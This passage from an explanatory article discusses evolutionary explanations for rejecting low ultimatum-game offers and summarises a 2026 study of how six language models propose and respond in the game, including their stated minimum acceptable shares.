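The evidence against the mistake models is good, but it doesn't prove that refusal evolved as a commitment. People might have acquired a habit of retaliating in repeated dealings and carried it over to games they play only once. The Falk experiment is compatible with this, because retaliation also makes more sense against someone who had a choice.

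An evolved commitment to refusing low offers would also attract pretenders, who look committed but sometimes accept such offers. As pretenders spread, proposers have less reason to believe the signs of commitment and more reason to try low offers, and sincere refusers lose money by rejecting them. But if everyone became willing to accept anything, a recognisable refuser would again do well, so neither universal commitment nor its complete absence is stable.

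Evolution also wouldn't limit people to defending a fair share. A gangster who destroys businesses that pay too little protection money is also refusing low offers, and victims who expect this pay more. The same mechanism can support a demand for $5 or for $9.

### Language models

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six language models as both proposers and responders, with stakes from $10 to $10,000, and the results depended heavily on the model. Most of the models were small enough to run on a laptop, and none were among today's strongest. The average offer ranged from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for the smaller of two Llama models. The size of the stakes, and whether each player was a person or an AI, explained 84–94% of the variation in offers for four of the models, but only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. As responders, the models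 named the lowest share they would accept, which averaged from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 46.7% for Mistral. If GPT-5 mini would act on its stated minimum, it is easy to exploit, since a proposer that recognised it could offer about 1%. The smaller Llama model demanded at least half when advising a person but said it would accept very little when playing for itself against another AI, so a proposer would also need to know whom it was acting for. Araujo and Uhlig didn't test whether the models would stick to these minimums when they received an actual offer.
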